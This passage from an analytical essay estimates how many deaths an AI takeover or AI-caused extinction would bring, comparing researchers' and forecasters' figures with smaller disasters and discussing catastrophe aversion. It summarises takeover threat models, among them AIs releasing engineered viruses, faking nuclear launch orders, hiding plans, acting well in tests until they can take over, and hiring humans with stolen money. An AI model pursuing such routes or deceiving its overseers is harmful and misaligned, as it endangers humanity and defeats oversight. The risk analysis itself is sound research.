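With 8 billion people alive, extinction contributes 2 billion of the expected deaths from a takeover, and outcomes with survivors contribute 2.1 billion. Extinction therefore accounts for just under half of the total, which puts the narrow claim almost exactly on the borderline.

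A modest change in one guess is enough to make extinction account for most of the expected deaths. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt later raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and the estimated chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25%. With the other figures unchanged, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32% and the average toll to about 57% of humanity. Extinction then accounts for about 55% of the expected deaths.

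Greenblatt's definitions differ slightly from a plain count of deaths. They count people as dead if AIs alter their minds without consent so much that they become very different people. They also count extinction if the takeover causes it within 300 years. But an extinction 200 years after a takeover would mostly kill people who weren't alive at the time of the takeover, and this report excludes them from expected deaths.

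### Would caring a little be enough?

The estimate depends heavily on the 85% chance of a small motive, and much of that depends on trade. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own reasons at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them a motive at about 75%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 84%

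However, the 75% depends on the AIs being interested in such trades and on nobody offering them more to do something else with humans. If there were only a 50% chance that both conditions held, the 84% would fall to 59%. One commenter put the chance that the AIs would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. Using that estimate in Greenblatt's calculation gives a roughly 90% chance that industrial expansion would kill most or all of humanity.

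Another commenter argued that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still leave them no resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping the humans. Greenblatt replied that people often care in a different way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought this a poor model of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

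In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth just because the sacrifice was small. A superintelligence that captured all of the Sun's output would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. The comparison supports Yudkowsky's point, which Greenblatt accepts, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no other motive to spare the Earth.

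Paul Christiano expects AI systems to care at least a little about humans, mainly because humans, the only advanced minds we can observe, spend far more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of weaker creatures. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to appear kind. Critics answer that one species is a poor basis for predicting how very different minds would turn out. Humans also kill large numbers of animals when it serves some other purpose, so their example is less reassuring about the deaths that a takeover itself might cause.

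### The case for near-certain death

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* gives several reasons why a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity. People need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which an AI could put to other uses. People could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if the AI had nothing to fear from people, waste products and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

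MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. This figure allows for the possibility that AI systems never take power, so if extinction could come only through a takeover, their estimate of the chance of extinction given a takeover must be at least as high.

Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no reason to spare humans would kill them all, so the dispute is about whether they would have such a reason. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that a slight concern for people would probably turn out badly for them. The AI's other preferences would distort that concern, and the AI might edit people to suit itself, much as humans might edit painful parasites out of nature. It might also digitise everyone, or grant wishes so carelessly that people destroyed themselves.

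These examples are better evidence that the future would be bad than that people would die. In some of them, people survive under rules that make them miserable, which adds nothing to expected deaths. Whether the edited people count as dead depends on the definition of death. The supplement calls even a small enclosure of happy humans unlikely, but its argument is again that AIs would probably want something slightly different.

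Soares, replying to Greenblatt as So8res, doubted that alien trade was as likely as Greenblatt thought. An AI might store copies of people's brains to sell later, but most people would call the process death. By contrast, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs endorsed human welfare even slightly, they would probably leave people alive and fairly comfortable, though permanently without power. It still allows for catastrophic harm or extinction during the transition.

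### Would AIs need to kill people to win?

Several commenters thought that Greenblatt underestimated deaths from the takeover itself. They argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove them all at once by releasing an engineered virus. Greenblatt's estimate was based partly on the fact that human coups usually kill few people. The commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas AIs with robots would not need one.

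Greenblatt replied that mass killing could also provoke a stronger response, while patient AIs could gain power gradually. An AI would have little reason to kill 90% of people if killing 30% made victory just as likely. Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and the commenter largely agreed. Such a war would add deaths to the extreme tail without making extinction much more likely.

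AIs that are weak when they try to take power have more reason to kill people in order to win, but very powerful ones could destroy the human habitat faster. Competition makes both dangers worse, because an AI with rivals has less time to wait and more to lose by sparing people.

### Half of humanity, or nearly everyone?

John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt mainly about outcomes in which billions die and the rest survive. Levin argues that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For only some people to die, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them but too little to prevent billions of deaths.

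This argument is strongest for an AI that humans could still hurt. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humanity almost harmless using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, it could defeat a rebellion without killing everyone. Levin points out that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona. If future systems behaved similarly, calculations about a billionth of the galaxies might have little influence on their actions.

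The probabilities in Levin's two-humped estimate (29% for extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, 8% for a toll between 1% and 99%, and 63% for a lower one) are not conditional on a takeover. Levin's only conditional figure is an average toll of 89%. The figures fit together if "takeover" means the 37% of outcomes in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle group kills half of humanity on average:

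(29 + 4)/37 = 89%

This reading excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which makes the average death toll from a takeover look higher. If such takeovers had a 6% chance of happening and Levin's 63% included them, the average would fall to about 77%.

The table compares the estimates. It uses the same reading of Levin's figures and counts the zoo-like outcomes as extinction.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction, given takeover | Average share of humanity killed | Extinction's share of the deaths |
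|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, original figures | 25% | 51% | 49% |
| Greenblatt, later figures for industrial expansion | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| Levin | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| MIRI | over 90% | over 90% | over 90% |

Christiano's view is closer to Greenblatt's. Before joining OpenAI's board, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, so a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people. This implies that a takeover would kill between 25% and 75% of humanity on average. Christiano put another 9% on most people dying for other reasons soon after powerful AI arrives, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, so nearly half of the total risk of mass death didn't involve a takeover.

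Christiano's 2026 warnings are mostly about how likely a takeover is. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later, Christiano reportedly told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below 50%, so we can't infer from the remark what share of humanity Christiano now expects a takeover to kill.

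Researchers can study how current models treat people, but they can't test these estimates directly by giving a model control of the world. MIRI argues that behaviour in tests reveals little about what an AI would do with a real chance to take over, because even a modestly intelligent system could act well until it had that chance. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that people would survive. But a probability of death above 90% is also hard to justify, since nobody has observed the preferences of a superintelligence.

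### Converting a probability of doom into deaths

In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. People who attend such an event are likely to be more worried than other experts.

If we assume for now that all of this probability refers to AI takeover, multiplying it by 8 billion people and by three possible values for the average share killed gives the following expected deaths.

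| Average share of humanity killed | Expected deaths at the median, 25% | Expected deaths at the mean, 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 million | 680 million |
| 50% | 1 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 95% | 1.9 billion | 2.6 billion |

Expected deaths are 3.8 times as high with the highest toll as with the lowest. The middle half of the respondents' probabilities of doom ranged from 14% to 50%, a factor of 3.6. Disagreement about what happens after a takeover therefore affects expected deaths about as much as the respondents' disagreement about that probability.

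But the assumption behind the table is too strong. A human dictatorship could use AI to disempower everyone else permanently, or people could hand over control through deals that the AIs kept, which Greenblatt doesn't count as takeover. The question also covered extinction from any cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

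If only 15 of the 25 percentage points involved an AI takeover, and nobody died in the other outcomes, the median would imply 300 million, 600 million or 1.14 billion expected deaths. These figures are still far above the 7.2 million expected deaths from mid-scale disasters by 2050 implied by the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. With a 15% chance of takeover, expected deaths from takeover would fall below 7.2 million only if the average takeover killed less than 0.6% of humanity.

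## How unlikely must extinction be before smaller disasters matter more?

Most of the forecasts for this century imply that extinction from AI contributes more expected deaths than accidents and attacks that kill thousands of people. Critics reply that the forecast probabilities are far too high, or that nobody can estimate them. A calculation shows how far the probabilities would have to fall before smaller disasters contributed more expected deaths than extinction.

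### The break-even probability

Extinction contributes pN expected deaths, where p is its probability and N is the population. If all smaller disasters together contribute M, the two are equal when pN = M. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = M/N

In the three-disaster example, M is 500,500 and N is 8 billion, so p* is about 1 in 16,000. The example's chance of extinction, 1 in 1,000, is 16 times as high.

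| Expected deaths from all smaller disasters (M) | Break-even probability of extinction (p*) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 (0.00125%) |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 (0.125%) |
| 50 million | 1 in 160 (0.625%) |

The next table lists published estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. Its last column gives the expected deaths that smaller disasters would have to cause to match the expected deaths from extinction under each estimate. Vasco Grilo's estimate comes from a power law fitted to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes, and covers only AI malfunctions. The others are medians from the 2022 tournament.

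| Estimate | Probability of extinction from AI | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 8,000 |
| Grilo, by 2100 | 0.004% | 320,000 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 2.4 million |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 88 million |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 240 million |

M and p have to cover the same period. The 2026 expert forecasts implied between 2.6 million and 7.2 million expected deaths from mid-scale disasters by 2050, depending on the pace of AI progress. The break-even probability of extinction by 2050 is therefore between 1 in 3,100 and 1 in 1,100. The AI experts' 1.1% is far above this range, but the superforecasters' 0.03% is just below it. Catastrophes that kill billions and leave survivors also belong in M, and including them raises the break-even probability.

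Even sceptics of AI risk give high probabilities to bad outcomes over much longer periods. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, reports the forecasts that the two groups in the 2023 follow-up made for the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction caused by AI and the loss of at least half the population, and the concerned participants gave 40%. The two groups had differed by a factor of more than 100 on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100.

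### Averaging over models

Someone who isn't sure which model of a risk is right can average the models' probabilities, weighting each by how credible it seems. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of a model that puts the chance of extinction at one in a trillion, and gives 1% credence to a model that puts it at 1%. The average is

0.99 × 0.000000000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, which implies 800,000 expected deaths. The model that the analyst thinks is almost certainly right contributes less than a hundredth of one death. Extinction would still outweigh the smaller disasters in the three-disaster example if the credence in the second model fell to 0.63%.

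Averaging can also raise M. A 1% credence in a model where mid-scale disasters cause 100 million expected deaths adds 1 million to M. But one mid-scale disaster can kill at most a tenth as many people as extinction, so a small credence in an alarming model usually adds more to expected deaths from extinction than to M.

A critic put this argument to Grilo in an online discussion. The critic had guessed a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction and a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction in that time. He then applied an exponent of 1.6, the average from power laws fitted to battle deaths. With that exponent, a disaster is about 40 times as likely to kill at least 10% of humanity as to kill everyone. A 6% chance of extinction would imply a 239% chance of losing at least 10% of humanity, which is impossible.

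The critic answered that a superintelligence would kill either everyone or nobody, so its death toll would not follow a power law. The critic added that even someone 99% sure of the power law would get most of their probability of extinction from other models.

Grilo replied that a power law probably overestimates the chance of extinction. The probability has to reach zero at the size of the population, but a power law makes an increase from 8 billion to 16 billion deaths as likely as one from 4 billion to 8 billion. Grilo thinks the probability does fall faster at higher tolls in the records of wars and epidemics.

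This reply defends a low figure within one model but doesn't address how much credence other models deserve. Grilo put the chance of extinction in the next ten years below one in a million. For the average across models to be that low, Grilo's credence in the critic's 6% would have to be below 1 in 60,000. The record of past deaths can't justify so much confidence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend fitted to deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

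The averaging argument also has a weakness, because its result depends almost entirely on the credence given to the alarming model. If that credence drops from 1% to 0.1%, expected deaths drop from 800,000 to 80,000, but few people can tell whether they are 99% or 99.9% confident in the safe model.

### Unknown parameters and heavy tails

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about a model's parameters can produce a heavy tail even if the model itself has a thin one.

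To apply the argument to death tolls, suppose an analyst knows that the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, but has to estimate the curve's spread from a few past disasters. The true spread might be larger than the sample suggests, so the analyst averages over all possible values. Under standard assumptions, this gives the logarithm a Student's t distribution, whose tails fall much more slowly than a bell curve's. If there were no limit on the number of deaths, the expected toll would be infinite, however many disasters the analyst had observed.

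Estimating a hazard's spread from a few disasters can greatly increase the calculated chance of extinction. Suppose the median toll is 1,000 deaths, and about two thirds of disasters fall within a factor of 10 of the median. If the analyst knows this spread exactly, the chance that a disaster is strong enough to kill 8 billion people is about 2.5 in a trillion. If the analyst has estimated the same spread from only five disasters, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. If deaths are capped at 8 billion, extinction contributes 0.02 expected deaths per disaster in the first case and 3.9 million in the second.

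More data lower the estimated chance of extinction. With 30 disasters, it falls to about 1 in 17 million, so extinction contributes about 460 expected deaths, far fewer than smaller disasters do.

Expected deaths can't be infinite, because extinction can contribute at most its probability, p, times 8 billion. Weitzman's own version of the argument concerned economic welfare, and he assumed that the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. For deaths, the analyst still needs a value for p, which Weitzman's argument doesn't supply. Unknown parameters are a good reason to distrust a figure like one in a trillion, but they don't show whether to replace it with one in a million or 1%.

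### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify any of these values. Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Theory can sometimes make up for missing records, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to larger ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress or the loss of control over AI.

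That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. The middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, which implies 20 million to 960 million expected deaths. Discussion didn't narrow the gap between experts and superforecasters, and neither side materially changed the other's views in four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

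A good track record can't settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster reports the wrong probability for only one event in a hundred, and the scoring penalty for each error is tiny.

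If the minimum forecast is e, the two forecasters' logarithmic scores differ by roughly e² on average, and it takes roughly 1/e⁴ forecasts to distinguish a difference that small from chance. When e is 1%, that is 100 million forecasts. The Brier score, which averages squared errors, requires about 1/e⁶, or a trillion. So no realistic record could show that someone who gave extinction a 1% chance should have said one in a million. A 1% chance implies 80 million expected deaths, while one in a million implies 8,000.

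Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. Some evidence of this comes from the tournament, where about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk.

They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But they acknowledge in a note that the rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, which can be far above the median. The mean is the right number for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it is not a bias here.

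The averaging argument faces a similar objection. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the chance of error in a risk assessment often matters most when the risk is improbable and severe. They find this reasonable, but point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. The 1% credence in the averaging example is a guess at such a chance.

They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, because of a probability that nobody can justify to the people affected. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that someone who distrusts every estimate also can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

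The same answer applies to the break-even calculation. Anyone who concludes that smaller disasters matter more than extinction must also justify believing that p is below p*. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described a 15% probability of doom as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that 15% was about a thousand times too high to be called that. Yet even a 0.015% chance of extinction, a thousandth of Khan's figure, would imply 1.2 million expected deaths, more than twice the total from smaller disasters in the three-disaster example.

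Others defend numerical forecasts or suggest supplementing them. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still be useful for policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods that don't require probabilities.

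### Percentages and odds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that the form of a question can change the answer enormously. When they surveyed 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with the same sample, they first listed ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million.

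The first answer implies 160 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 270 deaths. Every break-even probability in the table at the start of this section falls between the two answers.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so the format may not be the only cause. Several of the examples were very improbable events, which could have pulled the answers down. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested showing some people tiny probabilities as percentages and others common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

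An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If the odds format divided the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1,000 and the experts' 3% by 10,000, the results would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both would be below the break-even probability even if smaller disasters caused only 100,000 expected deaths.

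The form of a question affects AI researchers' forecasts on at least one related subject. In the survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question. This doesn't show that asking differently would lower experts' extinction forecasts by a factor of thousands. But Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

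### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

RAND, a US research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI might cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, summarised its findings in a 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

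They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They considered pathogens a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of designed pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

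None of these scenarios could happen by accident. According to Vermeer, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. The team asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, so their work doesn't give a probability of extinction.

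*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on LessWrong, calls the main conclusion "vastly overconfident" and says the study leaves out much of the reasoning that worries leading AI scientists. An AI could, for example, steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. The reply concedes that this is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

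Extinction isn't negligible just because it requires four things at once. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of all four occurring together would be 1 in 10,000, which is still above the break-even probability in the three-disaster example. Each chance would have to be below about 9% for the combined probability to fall below break-even. The four are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that could control critical infrastructure might well be able to deceive people and manage without them.

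RAND's findings matter more for the narrow claim than for the wide one. A pathogen that left 800,000 survivors would kill 99.99% as many people as extinction would. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore barely changes expected deaths, unless it also means that far more people would survive.

### Which average of the forecasts?

People who accept the forecasts still have to decide how to combine them. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, converted 163 tournament forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into annual probabilities, leaving out seven forecasters who had answered exactly zero. The last column of the table multiplies each average by 8 billion.

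| Average | Annual probability of extinction from AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12% | 9.6 million |
| Median | 0.013% | 1 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 440,000 |

The geometric mean of n forecasts is the nth root of their product. Taking it effectively averages the forecasts' orders of magnitude, so very low forecasts greatly reduce the result.

Expected deaths vary by a factor of about 22 depending on which average is used. But all three figures exceed the roughly 300,000 deaths a year from mid-scale disasters that the 2026 forecasts imply if AI progress is rapid. The comparison is closer for the next few decades, because the annual figures spread the risk evenly, whereas the tournament forecasters put most of it later in the century.

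The geometric mean can give strange estimates of expected deaths. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible, and one gives extinction a 10% chance while the other gives it one in a million. The arithmetic mean is 5%, or 400 million expected deaths, and the geometric mean is 0.03%, or 2.5 million. Now suppose the second forecaster switches to one in a trillion. This lowers that forecaster's expected deaths from 8,000 to almost none. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls a thousandfold. A single forecast of zero would reduce it to zero. However, the geometric mean also limits the influence of one very high forecast, which is useful if high forecasts are more likely to be mistakes than low ones.

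### Reference classes

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI extinction has no reference class is open to challenge. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and measured how often they ended badly. The estimates for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Even the lowest estimate implies 800,000 expected deaths, so Freitas-Groff argues that concern about AI doesn't depend on vanishingly small probabilities.

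Whether extinction outweighs smaller disasters depends heavily on the comparison class used to estimate its probability. One class, species that died out after a much more capable species appeared, as many large animals did when humans arrived, gives a weighted mean of 6.7%, or 540 million expected deaths. Another, known threats to humanity such as asteroids and supernovae, gives a weighted mean of 0.0054%, or 430,000 expected deaths, which is slightly below the total from smaller disasters in the three-disaster example.

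A third class, inventions that once seemed threatening, gives estimates between 0.6% and 6%. No invention has caused extinction, so the result depends on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff uses a formula that gives the next invention a chance of

0.5/(n + 1)

after n inventions without an extinction. After 81 of them, the chance is 0.6%. But before any inventions at all, the formula gives a 50% chance that a threatening invention ends humanity. Replacing 0.5 with 0.01, and so starting from a 1% chance, would give 0.012% after the same 81 inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges this dependence and offers all the figures as a starting point for further judgement.

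Narayanan and Kapoor object that animal extinctions and past inventions are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Their objection is too strong, because a claim about what more intelligent beings do to weaker ones should fit the cases we can observe. But people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which cases are relevant, so choosing a reference class still requires judgement.

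### A distribution over the risk itself

Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the usual way of combining judgements overstates the risk. The essay breaks a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI into six steps that must all happen. One is that safe systems are harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, and another is that AI becomes powerful enough to disempower humanity permanently. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average estimates for the six steps gave 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%.

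Bates then replaced the averages with the full spread of answers to each step. Because a single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, most combinations of answers gave a low risk. Bates's best estimate is 1.6%, and by this analysis the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

A smaller example shows why this matters less for expected deaths. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and each is equally likely to have a 90% or a 1% chance of happening. In seven cases out of eight, at least one step has the low value and the overall risk is below 1%. In the eighth case, the risk is 73%. The average over all eight cases is 9.4%, the same as multiplying the average chances of the three steps. If the catastrophe killed everyone, expected deaths would be about 750 million, even though the risk is probably below 1%.

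So a wide spread lowers the typical risk without lowering the mean, as long as the uncertainties about the steps are independent. If the steps' probabilities tend to be high or low together, the mean is higher. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, disagreed about whether a geometric mean was the right summary of such a distribution. The ordinary mean is the right one for calculating expected deaths.

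Bates's own figure of 1.6% is also high enough to matter. It is the chance of permanent disempowerment, which might leave many people alive. If a quarter of such catastrophes ended in extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses for AI takeovers, the chance of extinction would be 0.4%, which amounts to 32 million expected deaths. Bates recommends more research into whether the real risk is high or low, since the average may describe neither case well.

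### Accuracy about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. On the near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute later checked, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress.

This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations, that anyone who does use extinction forecasts should prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts. But it doesn't show that the experts' higher forecasts of extinction are right. If extinction from AI requires powerful AI, its probability is the product of two others:

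P(extinction) = P(powerful AI) × P(extinction | powerful AI)

The speed of AI progress is evidence mainly about how likely powerful AI is to arrive, while most of the disagreement is about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe if it does. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and the concerned participants gave it 88%. If the sceptics were certain it would arrive by then, but thought it no more dangerous, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

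Short-term results have done little to show who is right about the second factor. Karger reports that the two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030, and even the most informative one was likely to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between them. The institute's check of the 2022 tournament also found no meaningful relationship between experts' near-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts of risk. But members of the public who made more accurate near-term forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk.

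Faster progress could still raise the second factor, by leaving less time for safety research and for governments to respond. It also has a much larger effect on forecasts for earlier dates. Suppose a forecaster put the chance of powerful AI by 2050 at 20% and the chance of extinction by then at 0.03%. If the forecaster raises the 20% to 80% because of recent progress, and nothing else changes, the chance of extinction rises to 0.12%. This moves it from just below the break-even range for 2050 to above the whole range.

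## Is one huge disaster worse than many small ones with the same death toll?

The calculations so far count every death equally, so a disaster that kills 1,000 people is exactly as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Public reactions suggest that many people see it differently. When a fire on a train at Kaprun killed 155 people, Austria held two days of national mourning and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would use that word for them, and the steady fall in road deaths had been a cause for celebration. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, uses this comparison to ask whether it is worse, morally or socially, for people to die in one accident than in many. (Stefánsson dates the fire to 2010 as well, but it happened in 2000.)

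Extinction's share of the overall harm is larger than its share of expected deaths if one large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total toll, and smaller if the large disaster is less bad.

### Catastrophe aversion

The Austrian roads killed more people than the fire, so the comparison mixes the number of deaths with the way they are grouped. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, separate the two by keeping expected deaths fixed and changing only how widely the possible tolls are spread. They call a distribution of death tolls D more catastrophic than another, D′, if

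E[f(D)] ≤ E[f(D′)]

for every concave function f, which means every function whose graph is straight or bends downwards. Straight lines can rise or fall, so the condition can hold only if D and D′ have the same mean. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for D′, the narrower distribution. The opposite preference is catastrophe acceptance, and someone who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. Anyone who judges risks by expected deaths alone is neutral.

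The US president and vice-president do not fly together. Suppose each flight has a 1% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. If they share a plane, the chance that both die is 1%. If they take separate planes, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies is 1.98%. Expected deaths between the two leaders are 0.02 either way, but catastrophe aversion favours separate planes.

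The economist Thomas Schelling gave an example in which people may prefer to risk dying together. A family of four has to fly and knows that one of four planes is defective, but not which one. Each person has the same chance of survival however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, there is little risk that some will be left to mourn the others. The family wants to avoid bereavement, whereas a government wants someone to survive who can take over.

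### How fast badness grows with the toll

A simple way to express these attitudes is to set the badness of a disaster that kills N people at N^γ. Badness then grows faster than the death toll if γ is above 1 (catastrophe aversion) and more slowly if γ is below 1 (catastrophe acceptance). For example, a disaster that kills 1,000 people is as bad as about 31,600 separate deaths if γ = 1.5, but only about 32 if γ = 0.5.

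The table multiplies badness by probability in the three-disaster example and gives each disaster's share of the total.

| Badness of N deaths | Small disaster (1,000 deaths) | Large disaster (10 million) | Extinction (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.5 | 6% | 60% | 34% |
| N (expected deaths) | 0.006% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| N^1.5 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Extinction accounts for less than half of the expected harm only when γ is below about 0.59. A value that low has strange consequences for the largest tolls. With γ = 0.5, the death of all 8 billion people is only as bad as about 89,000 separate deaths, roughly half the number of people who die worldwide on an ordinary day.

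The wide claim also still holds under considerable catastrophe acceptance if we accept the 2026 expert forecasts. With γ = 0.5, the extreme tail's minimum share falls from 75% to 51% if AI progress is slow and from 85% to 70% if it is rapid.

Those figures assume at most one disaster. If there are several, the result depends on how we count them. Stefánsson discusses a decision to raise the speed limit that causes 155 additional road deaths over four months. We might treat these deaths as one catastrophe because they have a single cause, or as many unconnected accidents. A software flaw that made self-driving cars kill 1,000 people in 1,000 crashes would raise the same problem. With γ = 1.5, those deaths are 32 times as bad if we count them as one disaster as they are if we count them as 1,000 separate ones.

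With γ = 0.5, grouping has the opposite effect. If counted separately, eighteen disasters that each killed 1,000 people would be as bad as the minimum contribution of the extreme tail under the experts' 2% forecast. If counted as a single toll of 18,000, they would be less than a quarter as bad. Expected deaths avoid this problem because the total is the same however we group the deaths.

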